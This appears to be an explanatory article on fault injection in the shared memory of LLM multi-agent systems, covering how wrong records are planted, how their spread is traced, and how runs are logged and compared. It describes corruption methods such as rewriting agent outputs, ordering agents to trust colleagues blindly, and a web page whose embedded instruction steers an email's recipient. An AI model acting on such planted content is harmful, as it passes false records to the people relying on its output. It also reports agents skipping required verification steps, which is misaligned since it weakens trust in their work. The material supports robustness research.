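# Fault injection in the shared memory of multi-agent systems: how the spread and persistence of a wrong record are measured

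## What a shared record is and why researchers corrupt one on purpose

Fault injection in shared memory is a method for testing how a team of AI agents handles a mistake. A researcher puts a wrong entry into a store the agents share and lets the team continue its task. The researcher then checks the logs to see which agents read the entry, what they did with it and whether any of them corrected it. The name and most of the vocabulary come from dependability engineering, the branch of computing that tries to keep systems trustworthy when parts of them go wrong.

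### Agents and the state they share

*Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent in the usual textbook way, as something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them by itself in pursuit of a goal. Current agents make decisions using a large language model (LLM), a program that takes text as input and produces more text. Software around the model turns some of that output into actions, such as running a search or saving a file, and adds the results to the model's next input. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that interact. They often run on the same model with different instructions, so that one plans the work and another checks it.

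An LLM can use only what it learned in training and what is in its current input. In a team with a researcher agent and a writer agent, the writer can therefore use the researcher's findings only if they are added to its input. The researcher can send them in a message, in which case the sender decides who receives them. The alternative is shared state, which is any store that several agents read and write during a task, such as a common memory, a plan or a file. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers typically build it as a shared dictionary, a database or a structured document.

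Shared state saves a good deal of messaging, but the agent that writes a record may not know who will later rely on it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of persistent memory in LLM agents, describes this as a change in the problem itself, because a fact that one agent writes may guide another's actions.

A wrong record can also damage answers at any later turn while it remains in the store. The experiments in *ConsistencyGate* (2026) concern an agent's memory over a long interaction rather than a team's shared store, but the mechanism is the same. In one example, a stored note gives Alice's graduation year as 2015, but the source text has 2012. The false note is as recent and as relevant to a question about Alice as the correct one would be, so a search that ranks by relevance or recency would not rank it lower.

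### One cycle of a blackboard

The classic form of shared state is the blackboard. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a 1970s program in which independent modules, each specializing in sounds, words or grammar, communicated by posting hypotheses to a global database called the blackboard. Every hypothesis carried a credibility rating because the modules were prone to error.

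*Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network* (Corkill and Lesser, 1984) describes an early case of trouble with wrong hypotheses. Researchers had distributed Hearsay-II across three nodes that sent each other their best hypotheses. A node with noisy data would often quickly reach an inaccurate solution and transmit it, which distracted the nodes with better data from their own work.

Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, rebuilt the design with language models. In each round of their system, LbMAS, an LLM control unit reads the question and the current board and picks the agents that should act. The first agent receives the whole board as its prompt and writes its output back to the board. The next agent's prompt includes that output, so an entry can influence a second agent within the same round. When all the chosen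 agents have written, the control unit reads the board again and makes a new selection. The run stops when an agent called the decider finds enough on the board to give an answer, or after a fixed number of rounds, four in the published experiments.

Besides the decider and a planner, LbMAS has three standing roles that bear on mistakes:

- The critic points out errors in what other agents have posted and makes them think again.
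- The conflict-resolver looks for messages that contradict each other and sends their authors to a private part of the board to discuss the matter, after which each posts a new message.
- The cleaner removes useless or redundant messages.

The conflict-resolver can't detect a wrong number that contradicts nothing else on the board, and the cleaner looks only for redundancy. That leaves the critic, which has to doubt the number on its merits. Han and Zhang removed the separate memory that LLM agents commonly have because the board already holds everything, and this shortens the prompts. As a result, if someone alters an entry on the board, no agent has the old value in a memory of its own.

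*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) describes a design without a controller. Agents take work from a queue whenever they are free, and build on or correct earlier findings by appending to a shared context. The sample blackboard in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* settles conflicts in favour of the entry with the higher confidence value. That is reasonable if the value reflects evidence, as the ratings in Hearsay-II did. If it reflects only how sure the writing agent was, a wrong entry written with high confidence will replace a correct one written with less.

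Nakamura and colleagues chose the blackboard for Terrarium, their testbed for attacks on agent teams, because they wanted a central channel where they could inspect and configure what passes between agents. An experimenter who wants to plant an error and follow it needs a similar channel.

### A supplier report with one wrong entry

For example, a team of five agents (a planner, a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a checker) might have to produce a report on a supplier and a delivery schedule. The agents share a table of facts, and one row reads "delivery 12 days". At step 3 of the 14-step run, the experimenter changes that row, and the altered row is called the planted record.

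| Step | Who | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Experimenter | Changes "delivery 12 days" to "delivery 21 days" |
| 4 | Researcher | Reads the entry and ignores it |
| 6 | Analyst | Reads the entry and writes a wrong cost figure |
| 7 | Writer | Reads the entry and the cost figure and writes a wrong draft |
| 9 | Checker | Spots that the delivery time is wrong |
| 10 | Checker | Corrects the entry, but not the cost figure or the draft |
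| 12 | Writer | Delivers a wrong report |
| 13 | Planner | Delivers a correct schedule |

The cost figure and the draft are derived records, which are entries that an agent wrote based on another entry. Because of them, the team can deliver a wrong report two steps after the checker has corrected the original mistake.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard engineering definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers to its users departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a later failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. It is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise.

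In the supplier run, the delivery of the wrong report at step 12 is a failure and the analyst's cost figure is an error. The planted "21 days" is harder to classify. Avižienis and colleagues count stored information as part of a system's state, so on a strict reading the experimenter's edit is the fault and the altered row is already an error. But one can also define the system as only the five agents and treat the table as an outside source of data. The altered row is then an external fault, dormant at step 4, when the researcher ignores it, and active at step 6, when the analyst uses it. This second reading suits the experiments better because the experimenter controls the planted record and studies how the agents respond to it.

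Under the 2004 definitions, an external fault does harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, an internal weakness that lets the fault in. Corrupting a record on purpose can therefore reveal such a weakness. Here, the weakness was that the analyst copied a number from the table without checking it, and the analyst would presumably have done the same with a number that was wrong by accident.

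Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of a system and so never cause a failure. They also allow for partial failure, in which a system loses some of its functions and keeps others. The supplier team failed partially, because its report was wrong but its schedule was correct.

### From hardware to agents

Engineers seldom study faults by waiting for them to occur. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, explain that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to reproduce on a live system. With fault injection, the engineer deliberately causes a fault at a chosen point and can repeat it at will.

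Zhou and colleagues trace fault injection to tools that imitated hardware faults by altering the state of a processor or its memory. Later tools applied it to distributed software. FATE makes input and output operations fail in various combinations, and NetEm delays, drops, duplicates or corrupts real network traffic. In chaos engineering, engineers inject controlled faults into production systems to check that the systems can withstand them.

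Researchers have only recently applied fault injection to LLM agents. A tool called AgentChaos alters the language model's responses. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents another tool, which applies fault-injection rules at points such as model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and marks the affected operation in the trace so that researchers can find it later. Zhou and colleagues intercept messages after one agent has produced them and before the next has read them. Corrupting a shared record is the same technique applied to the shared store.

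Fault injection is more necessary with agents because their faults can easily go unnoticed. A lost message tends to cause a timeout or some other visible symptom, but agents can still read a message with the wrong content and carry on working. Zhou and colleagues had full detection records for 8,335 failed runs, and 20.7% of these showed no sign of a problem when the fault occurred. The share was 26.3% when they had corrupted the meaning of a message, 76.2% when they had removed part of its content, and zero when evidence never arrived at the final handoff. These faults were in messages rather than in a shared store, but a wrong number in a well-formed table row can go unnoticed in the same way.

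Agents also fail when no fault is injected, so each faulted run needs a control run for comparison. Zhou and colleagues ran every task a second time through the same interception software, with the messages unchanged. For the supplier task, a control run would use the same five agents and settings and leave the row at 12 days.

### Why the final result is not enough

Scoring these experiments by whether the team still got the task right can miss an error that an agent accepted. Suppose the supplier report had only to establish whether the goods would arrive within a month. The answer is yes whether the record says 12 days or 21. A team whose analyst accepted the wrong number would therefore pass, as would a team whose checker looked up the supplier's offer and rejected the entry, and a team in which nobody read the entry. If the deadline were two weeks instead, the first team would fail.

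Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that quite different patterns of adopting and correcting an error can lead to the same verdict on the final answer. They therefore compare a disturbed run with an undisturbed one at each agent's input and output, and judge separately whether the final answer is correct.

A run can succeed even though a fault affected the agents' work, and this is not rare. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, 1,457 runs succeeded even though the trace showed that the fault had changed something downstream, about one in ten of the runs with such a change. Some runs in their experiments succeeded because an intact copy of the evidence reached the deciding agent by another path. Those successes reflect how the agents were connected and are little evidence of the agents' judgement.

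*AgentFaultBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovery from faulty tools, checks both the state an agent leaves behind and the procedure it followed. In 318 of 1,879 scored runs, the agent left the correct state but did not meet the full requirements. All 318 runs lacked a properly formatted final answer, so skipped checks were not the only reason they fell short, but in 311 of them the agent had also skipped reads that the task required. GPT-4.1, working without a fault and under neutral instructions, reached the correct state in all 32 of its cases but omitted the required reads and verification in 15.

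Agents sometimes recover from errors they overlook because their environment exposes them. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software-engineering agents overlooked their own mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because a failing test or an error message revealed the problem. A wrong entry in a fact table, such as a delivery time that is off by nine days, triggers no such signal.

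*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents that had issued a malformed tool call because of a hardware fault still completed the task in 3.3% to 25.9% of cases. Some noticed that the change they intended had not happened and tried again, while others compared the call with the tool's specification and reformulated it. Both are forms of recovery, but researchers need the record of the agent's later turns to distinguish them from luck.

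It is also hard to tell from a failed task whether the agents noticed an error. The computer-use agents in *Locating Hidden Failures* usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they rarely managed to fix what they had noticed. In the supplier report, the checker could likewise notice the error and fail to fix it, and the reader would receive the same wrong cost figure as if the checker had never looked at the table.

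## Choosing which record to corrupt, where and when

The experimenter's edit partly determined what the checker could do in the supplier run. The table accepted the wrong number, other agents used the row, and the supplier's offer still showed the right figure. A different edit to the same run would have tested something else. The experimenter therefore has to choose what kind of error to plant, where in the team's work to plant it, when to do so and how to word it.

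### Kinds of wrong entry

Wrong entries differ in what it takes to catch them:

- A malformed entry breaks the format of the store, such as "about three weeks" in a column that takes whole numbers.
- An unauthorised write comes from an agent that may not change the field, such as a writer who overwrites a figure that only the researcher may set.
- A stale value was correct once. The supplier may have promised 12 days in spring and 21 days since.
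- A well-formed false claim has the right format and comes from an agent with permission to write it, but it is wrong.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBoard*, tested all of these except stale values on three versions of a shared store. In the version they designed themselves, the shared state is a JSON document, meaning structured text with named fields, and agents cannot write to it directly. An agent that wants to change something submits a patch, which is a short list of edits that each name a field and a new value. An ordinary program called the kernel then checks that:

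1. the patch has valid syntax;
2. the agent has permission to write to every field the patch names;
3. the patch works on a temporary copy of the state;
4. the resulting copy fits the schema, which lists the permitted fields and the type of value each one takes;
5. the change respects any further rules for the task.

If the patch passes validation, the changed copy becomes the new shared state. If it fails, the kernel logs the patch and the reason it failed, and leaves the shared state unchanged. The other two stores were a plain blackboard and a blackboard with a JSON structure but without this validation. Zhang and colleagues injected 200 instances of each fault type into each store.

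| Injected fault | Plain blackboard | Structured JSON blackboard | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Wrong field or type | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Unauthorised write | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| False claim | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Endless loop stopped | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The first four rows give the share of injections that contaminated the store or, for false claims, that the store accepted without support. Lower is better. The last row, where higher is better, gives the share of repetitive, unproductive runs that the system halted, and does not concern a wrong record.

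The zeros for PatchBoard follow from its design. The kernel applies the same fixed rules every time, so a patch with broken syntax can get through only if the program has a bug. The structured blackboard stopped most malformed entries but let in about half of the unauthorised writes, presumably because a format specifies what a field may contain but not who may fill it.

None of this helps much against a false claim. In a supplier table with a field for delivery days, a false value of 21 is in the right field, has the right type and comes from an agent with permission to write there. No check compares it with the supplier's offer. Adding a JSON structure to the plain blackboard lowered the rate only from 0.70 to 0.66, which is within chance variation for 200 injections.

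PatchBoard's rate of 0.43 is clearly lower. A likely reason is its division of roles. One agent may add draft claims, but only a verifier may change their status, so a second agent has a chance to question each claim. Better formatting can't explain the difference. The advantage may not carry over to other tasks. When Zhang and colleagues ran 240 questions that required evidence from documents, PatchBoard and two rival systems had similar accuracy, and one of the rivals, Flock, had the lowest rate of unsupported claims.

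Stale values are harder to place. A PatchBoard agent can attach a condition to its patch so that the kernel rejects the patch if a field has changed since the agent read it. This catches an agent working from an old view of the table, but not a row that went out of date because the supplier changed its terms. The effect of a stale value also depends on how much the facts have changed since it was recorded. In the message experiments of Zhou and colleagues, among failed runs with complete detection records, 10.0% of failures went unnoticed when an old message was replayed, compared with 26.3% when a message's meaning was altered. In one family of tasks, every run with a replayed message still succeeded.

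An experimenter who wants to test the store's software should therefore plant malformed entries and unauthorised writes. Testing whether the agents notice mistakes requires a well-formed false claim, because the software will usually accept it and the agents will have to detect the error themselves.

### Plausible details and random text

A language model can recognise a false claim as damage if the claim is odd enough. *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) compared plausible errors with random text in the memory of a single agent, so its result does not directly concern teams. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, went through ten simulated days of conversation and rewrote its text memory each night from the day's transcript. Before each rewrite, Zou corrupted between 5% and 40% of the messages. One version of the corruption changed details to plausible wrong ones or substituted a message from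 an earlier day. The other either replaced messages with passages of *Moby-Dick* or inserted scattered words from the novel into them.

With 40% of messages corrupted, plausible errors lowered the agent's final recall from 76% to 60%, while random text left it at 76%. The agent's notes suggest that it detected random text more readily than plausible errors. In one run with random text, its memory held 112 notes that marked content as corrupted and no text from the novel, although the prompt had never mentioned corruption. In one run with plausible errors, its memory held one such note.

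Many facts occurred in more than one message, so Zou could also look at questions for which some copies of the answer were corrupted and at least one was intact. The agent answered 79% of 57 such questions correctly when the corruption was random text, but only 40% of 67 when it was plausible but wrong detail. Without corruption, it answered 75% correctly. The agent often followed the wrong detail even though it had also read a correct copy.

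These question sets are small and differ from each other, and a model that failed to recognise random text might store it. Even so, the gap is large enough to matter when designing an experiment. If a team of agents ignores gibberish in its shared memory, that is little evidence of how it would treat a wrong delivery time, and an agent may still use the wrong record when a correct copy exists elsewhere.

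Which kind of error is most harmful depends on the task. With the workflow held fixed, Zhou and colleagues found that altering the meaning of a message led to failure in 99.6% of runs on online shopping tasks but only 3.1% on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs. Removing part of the content led to failure in 53.0% of the shopping runs and 100% of the SWE-bench runs. The software workflow required explicit evidence for the final decision, and a partial message could lack it. A result from one task and one kind of error therefore can't show how robust a team is in general.

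### Plans, facts, intermediate results and messages

Studies of failed runs provide some evidence about where errors arise naturally. In *CAM*, Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined 100 failed runs of MetaGPT, a system in which agents with roles such as product manager and engineer write software together. They traced 83 of the failures to flawed intermediate outputs, such as a design that called for the wrong algorithm. When they corrected those outputs by hand and reran the system, 78 of the 83 runs succeeded. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of 95 failed runs, describes a common path for errors: an agent forms a wrong belief about the state of the task, another agent receives it, and some agent acts on it. Both findings support planting errors in the team's working material rather than breaking its tools.

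The widest comparison of places comes from Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*. They inject 15 types of fault through three mechanisms, none of which requires changes to the internal design of the system under test:

- Prompt modification changes the text that defines an agent's role or the task. An agent may receive two conflicting roles, for instance, or an order to trust a colleague unconditionally.
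- Response rewriting intercepts what an agent has produced and alters it before another agent or a tool receives it. A second language model, GPT-5-mini, makes the changes that require an understanding of the content, and a simple program makes the rest.
- Routing manipulation leaves the content of messages alone but repeats them, sends them back to their author or delivers them to the wrong agents.

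Response rewriting comes closest to planting a record. Five of the fault types that use it bear on plans, memory or facts:

| Fault type | What the injector does |
|---|---|
| Inexecutable plan | Adds circular dependencies, tools that do not exist or an impossible order of steps |
| Critical information loss | Removes constraints or parameters from a plan |
| Memory loss | Deletes early messages, or those of particular agents, from the history |
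| Context length violation | Compresses the history so far that the agent works from incomplete information |
| Hallucination | Replaces verified facts with plausible wrong ones, removes words such as "likely" or invents a step of reasoning |

Jia and colleagues tested the faults on three systems, each with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT wrote code in a linear sequence of roles that share a pool of messages. Table-Critic answered questions about tables in a closed loop, in which a judge checks each answer and sends flawed ones back for refinement. Camel, a pair of agents acting as user and assistant, shopped on a simulated website. The main measure is the robustness score, the number of tasks a system solves with the fault divided by the number it solves without it.

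Plan faults did much more damage in the linear design. With inexecutable plans, MetaGPT scored 55.9% with GPT-5 and 43.8% with DeepSeek-V3, while Table-Critic stayed above 89% with both. In a linear sequence, every later role builds on the plan and none can send it back. Jia and colleagues conclude that closed-loop designs neutralise more than 40% of the faults that cause linear ones to collapse.

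Invented facts hurt MetaGPT even more, with scores of 45.3% for GPT-5 and 23.3% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5, the stronger model, did better because it compared incoming information with the original task specification. Since agents can check records against the specification, a planted record that contradicts it is easier to catch than one that doesn't.

Critical information loss had the opposite pattern across systems. MetaGPT kept a score above 90% because later agents could recover missing details from the shared pool, whereas Camel, which has no such pool, fell to about 67%. If the experimenter corrupts the shared store itself, agents may lose this backup, so results for corrupted messages may understate the harm from a wrong shared record. Any agent that reads the store can also pick up the wrong record, while a fault in one message may initially reach only its recipient.

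The comparison of designs has weaknesses. Each system had its own kind of task, so the difference between MetaGPT and Table-Critic reflects the difference between coding and table tasks as well as that between linear and looped designs. Before any fault, Camel solved only 37.8% of its tasks with GPT-5 and 33.0% with DeepSeek-V3, so each of its scores is based on fewer than 100 tasks. Jia and colleagues also ran each task only once. An agent that solves a task half the time may fail on the second attempt without any fault, and repeating the fault-free runs would have shown how much of each drop was ordinary variation.

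Changes to prompts produced the most extreme results. When Jia and colleagues told MetaGPT's agents to trust others blindly, the system's score fell to zero. In Table-Critic, they told the judge to accept everything and then put errors into the work it had to judge. The score was 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3, which often did not follow the instruction, and 6.3% with GPT-5, which usually did. This is a useful test of whether models follow instructions, but it disables the check that a memory experiment is meant to observe. An experiment that measures how agents treat a wrong record should give the agents the same instructions as in the control run.

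Where the edit is made also determines which agents have a chance to reject it. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), the experimenters changed a tool call after the agent had written it and before the tool ran, for instance by replacing London with Manchester. The agent never saw the altered call, so it could not reject the wrong city and could only notice that the answer was about the wrong place. By contrast, every agent that reads an altered row in a shared table sees the wrong value and could reject it before acting.

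### Before or after the agents have seen the evidence

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, studied the timing of memory corruption in a single agent working on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The agent keeps a memory of its plan and the facts it has confirmed. If its input becomes cluttered, it can reset the conversation and continue with only its instructions, the question and this memory. Zhu and colleagues took runs that had otherwise succeeded and altered memory entries by hand at different points.

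| Moment of the edit | Altered entry | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Just after planning | Plan | Adopted it without objection and followed it to the end |
| Several steps after confirming a fact | Fact | Often noticed the inconsistency, but not reliably |
| After a reset | Fact confirmed before the reset | Never recovered |

The agent did not challenge the altered plan because it had not yet gathered any evidence, and a plausible plan looked just like the one it had written. In the middle of a run, the altered entry contradicted the search results that had produced the original fact, which were still in the agent's input. After the reset deleted those results, the agent had nothing to compare the entry with.

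Zhu and colleagues slightly overstate the last case when they call it undetectable in principle. The agent could still search the web and might have found the correct fact again, but it had no reason to look. As a remedy, they propose storing a pointer to the evidence with each fact, so that the agent can fetch the evidence again after a reset. They report only what they observed and give no detection rates, so the probe is better evidence for an explanation than for any estimate of how often agents notice a corrupted record.

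The explanation matters for teams because most agents that read a shared record, like the agent after a reset, don't have its source in their input. In the supplier run, the analyst never read the supplier's offer. Only an agent that had read the offer would have the right figure in its input, and that agent may not look at the row again.

An early mistake can also use up the rest of a run. In another case from Zhu and colleagues, an agent without the memory tools had to identify a company from several clues. On its fifth turn it settled on Coca-Cola instead of Bumble Bee Seafoods, then spent more than thirty turns looking for a song that fitted the wrong company before giving up on turn 47. Nobody had planted the mistake, but a wrong fact planted at the same point could have the same effect.

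A late fault can leave a team less chance to recover, as Zhou and colleagues found when they withheld messages in a set of web administration tasks. With DeepSeek and a sequential workflow, 72.2% of the matched runs succeeded when the lost message was an observation returned by a tool, but none did when it was the final handover of evidence. The earlier loss occurred in a loop in which the agents kept consulting the website. In 110 matched runs across two workflows, 82 received the table data again later, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 that did not receive it again failed. These experiments withheld messages rather than corrupting records, but a team likewise has more chances to correct a wrong entry if it will consult the source again.

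A planted record also needs time to show its effects. In the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* took from the Who&When collection, a fabricated fact typically led to a visible symptom after 5 steps, and a misread observation after 8.5. If the run ends two steps after the edit, the record will probably look harmless.

Tying the edit to an event is safer than tying it to a step number. Agents work at different speeds, so step 3 may come before the analyst's first reading in one run and after it in another. Zhou and colleagues defined their injection points by what a message carried, such as a request or a piece of evidence, and checked the log to confirm that each fault had arrived. They excluded 318 of the 16,200 scheduled faults because these never reached their target. If they had included them, a run that finished before its fault arrived could have been mistaken for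 one that withstood it.

### Making one small edit

If the experimenter rewrites a whole paragraph to insert one wrong number, an agent may react to the new style or to a detail that was accidentally dropped. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, designed for conversations in which a user first gives a wrong detail and later corrects it. A language model accepts an edit only if it replaces a single value and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. It rejects a change from "48" to "48 of her closest friends", for example, because that adds information. The new value must also be about as long as the old one. Restoring that one value undoes the edit, so it is easy to tell later whether an agent has corrected it.

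*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* gives useful examples of such edits: moving a date by 180 days, swapping one patient's identifier for another's, and replacing a drug with a related one. Each new value had the right format. The logs kept both the value the agent had written and the one the tool received. An experiment on shared memory needs the same pair of values for scoring, in a file the agents cannot open. Otherwise an agent might find the answer there, and the experimenter would mistake this for good judgement.

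Even a small edit changes more than the fact in question, since it also alters the text an agent reads. *MemDoctor* (2026) deals with this by means of a control edit. In one of its experiments, a wrong answer about a corrupted memory entry counts only under these conditions:

- The system answers the question correctly without any edit.
- It answers wrongly after the injected error but not after the control edit.
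- The error is still in memory at the end of the conversation.

For the supplier table, a suitable control edit would change "delivery 12 days" to "delivery time 12 days" at the same moment. The last condition suits *MemDoctor*, which tests whether a model can locate an error in its memory. It would be a mistake in a study of persistence, because it would discard every run in which the agents removed the error.

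With one edit per run, the experimenter can compare the run with its control and attribute a systematic difference to that edit. Two edits could amplify each other or cancel out, and the experimenter could not tell which from the final result. However, single edits miss faults that do harm only in combination. Lyu and colleagues found that, in 78.8% of cases, changing the programming language named in an intermediate output affected the correctness of the code only if they changed something else as well. Pairs of edits are therefore worth testing, but as a separate condition, after each edit has been tested alone.

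### The edit in the supplier run

The supplier run uses a well-formed false claim in a shared fact:

| Choice | Supplier run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of error | A wrong whole number in a valid row | The table accepts it, so an agent has to catch it |
| New value | 21 instead of 12 | Swapped digits are a believable slip, and no other row contains 21, which makes copies easier to find |
| Place | The table of facts | The analyst and the writer both rely on this row, and all agents keep their normal instructions |
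| Supplier's offer | Unchanged | The checker can find the correct figure if it looks |
| Moment | Step 3, before any agent reads the row | No agent has already seen "12 days" in the table, and 11 steps remain for the error to spread or for someone to correct it |
| Number of edits | One | The cost figure and the draft can be compared with those of a control run |
| Log | Old value, new value and time of the edit | The experimenter can check whether a later correction restores 12 |

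The task should also have a result that changes with the number, such as whether the goods will arrive within two weeks.

A second version of the experiment could make the same edit after step 6, when the analyst has already read the correct row. If the analyst reread the table, it would have both numbers in its input, and the run would test whether it notices the contradiction. In the original version, the analyst sees only 21 and has to decide whether to look for the supplier's offer.

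## Deciding which later steps the planted record affected

In the supplier run, the analyst reads "21 days" and then writes a wrong cost figure, so the planted record's effect is easy to see. The effect is harder to identify in a real log, which shows what each agent did after the edit but not what it would have done without the edit. A control run doesn't settle this by itself, because agents rarely do the same thing twice.

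### Why two runs differ without a fault

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and usually chooses among likely tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely token, which ought to make two runs identical. But rounding errors and the way a server batches requests can still change which token it picks when two are almost equally likely.

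Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times in each of twelve configurations on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified. Within a configuration, the share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the worst and best passes. One agent's runs typically diverged at token 5 with its usual temperature and at token 56 with temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were the same, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

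In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), identical runs of clinical agents also typically diverged at the first action in three of four test conditions.

Such variation is easy to mistake for an effect. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system that ranks possible rare diseases for a patient. The experimenters removed, one at a time, agents that act only after the ranking is complete and so can't change it. Because each rerun produced a new ranking, the share of 624 patients whose correct disease came first still moved by up to 2.4 percentage points. If the largest change had been treated as an effect of the removal, it would have meant that one of the removed agents had been harming the diagnosis.

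Researchers can remove some of the variation. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any remaining differences come from the model. For the supplier task, this would mean serving the supplier's offer from a fixed file instead of a live website. To look for the effect of a planted record despite the model's randomness, researchers commonly follow the record through the logs, judge what the agents wrote, or compare the run with control runs.

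### Following the record through the logs

Taint tracking is a technique from computer security in which a program marks untrusted data and passes the mark on to whatever uses that data. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, adapt it to teams of agents. They start from a set X₀ of items known to be wrong, which in the supplier run contains only the altered row. An item v is then tainted under this rule:

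`taint(v) ⇔ v ∈ X₀, or v consumed some u with taint(u) and t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u → v)`

An item is tainted if it is one of the original wrong items, or if it used a tainted item after that item became tainted. The timing condition matters in the second version of the supplier experiment, where the experimenter alters the row after step 6. The analyst read the row while it still held 12, so the cost figure is clean. Without times, the log would show only that the analyst read a row that is now wrong.

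In the original version, the rule gives the following result, assuming that the researcher writes a note after reading the row and the planner reads the corrected row:

| Step | Item | Tainted? | Actually wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Researcher's next note | Yes | No |
| 6 | Analyst's cost figure | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Writer's draft | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Checker's objection | Yes | No |
| 10 | Corrected row | Yes | No |
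| 12 | Report | Yes | Yes |
| 13 | Schedule | Yes | No |

Four of the seven marks are misleading. Even the correction is tainted, because the checker had to read the wrong row to object to it, and the taint then passes to the correct schedule. By default, Zhan and colleagues' software counts everything delivered to an agent as used. That is sensible for stopping a fault from doing harm, but a measurement made this way can't distinguish agents that ignored the record from agents that relied on it.

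The size of the overcount depends on the task. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave single agents tools that sometimes returned a plausible wrong value, then checked whether the agents used it. On school arithmetic with a calculator, five models used the wrong value in 184 of the 1,702 cases that an automatic detector could decide. When the same models looked up molecular energies in a database, they used the wrong value in 681 of 702 cases. The agents received the wrong value in all these cases, so counting every exposure as use would overstate use about ninefold in arithmetic and hardly at all in chemistry. The models could work out a sum themselves but had nothing to compare an energy with. A delivery time is more like an energy than a sum in this way.

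A taint rule can also miss effects. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that traditional taint tracking follows values through the memory of a deterministic program, whereas agents paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read. Zhan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by linking the whole items an agent received to those it produced, whatever the wording. But a record can influence which action an agent chooses. If a coordinator reads the planted record and decides the team doesn't need the checker, the main effect is a step that never happens, so there is no item to mark.

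*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence through agent systems, gives another example of influence without copied content. A web page may be safe to summarise but unsafe when an instruction in it determines who receives an email. The log would need to link the page to the choice of recipient as well as to the summary.

### What the log has to contain

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* describes llmmas-otel, an open fault-injection tool that also produces much of the log this kind of analysis needs. The tool uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what happens inside distributed software. It records each operation as a span, which is a record with named attributes, and the spans from one run form a trace.

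| Span | Main attributes | Use in the supplier run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent step | Agent and step number | Shows who acted at step 6 |
| Message sent or received | Sender, recipient, message ID, preview and hash of the text | Shows whether the analyst sent the cost figure to the writer |
| Tool call | Tool, call ID, optional preview and hash of the arguments | Shows whether the checker looked up the supplier's offer |
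| Model call | Model, request ID, optional preview and hash of the input | Shows whether the analyst had the same input in two runs |
| Any span with a fault | Type of fault, rule that triggered it, decision taken | Shows where the experimenter intervened |

A hash is a short code calculated from a text, so if two hashes differ, the texts do too. A fault only adds attributes to a span, so the traces of faulted and control runs have the same structure and a researcher can line them up. However, the tool can't yet inject memory faults or compare two traces automatically.

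For a shared store, the log must also include reads and writes. In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) studied agents that communicate through a shared workspace. They logged each read, each write (with the entry's ID and type), and the earlier items that each output depended on.

If an entry's value changes during the run, the log needs to identify which version an agent read, as well as the entry's ID. In the supplier run, the writer delivers a wrong report at step 12, after the checker has corrected the row. If the writer reread the row at step 11, a log that recorded only "delivery row" couldn't show which value the writer saw. Zhan and colleagues therefore identify each version by a hash of its content. The log should also keep a time or sequence number, because a row restored to its exact old text would have the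 same hash as before.

Agents can reduce the overcount by declaring which inputs they used. If the researcher declares only the supplier's offer as a source, the note at step 4 is not counted as affected. But an agent's declaration may be inaccurate, and omitting the planted record when the agent did use it would hide a real effect. It is safer to log both what the software delivered and what the agent declared, and to report the count under each.

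### Judging adoption from the text

To separate agents that used the record from agents that merely read it, someone has to look at what they wrote. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, define adoption of a false claim in two parts:

- **Direct entailment:** the agent's output logically implies the claim.
- **Implicit reliance:** the agent's conclusion or action would no longer hold without the claim, or with its opposite, in the agent's input.

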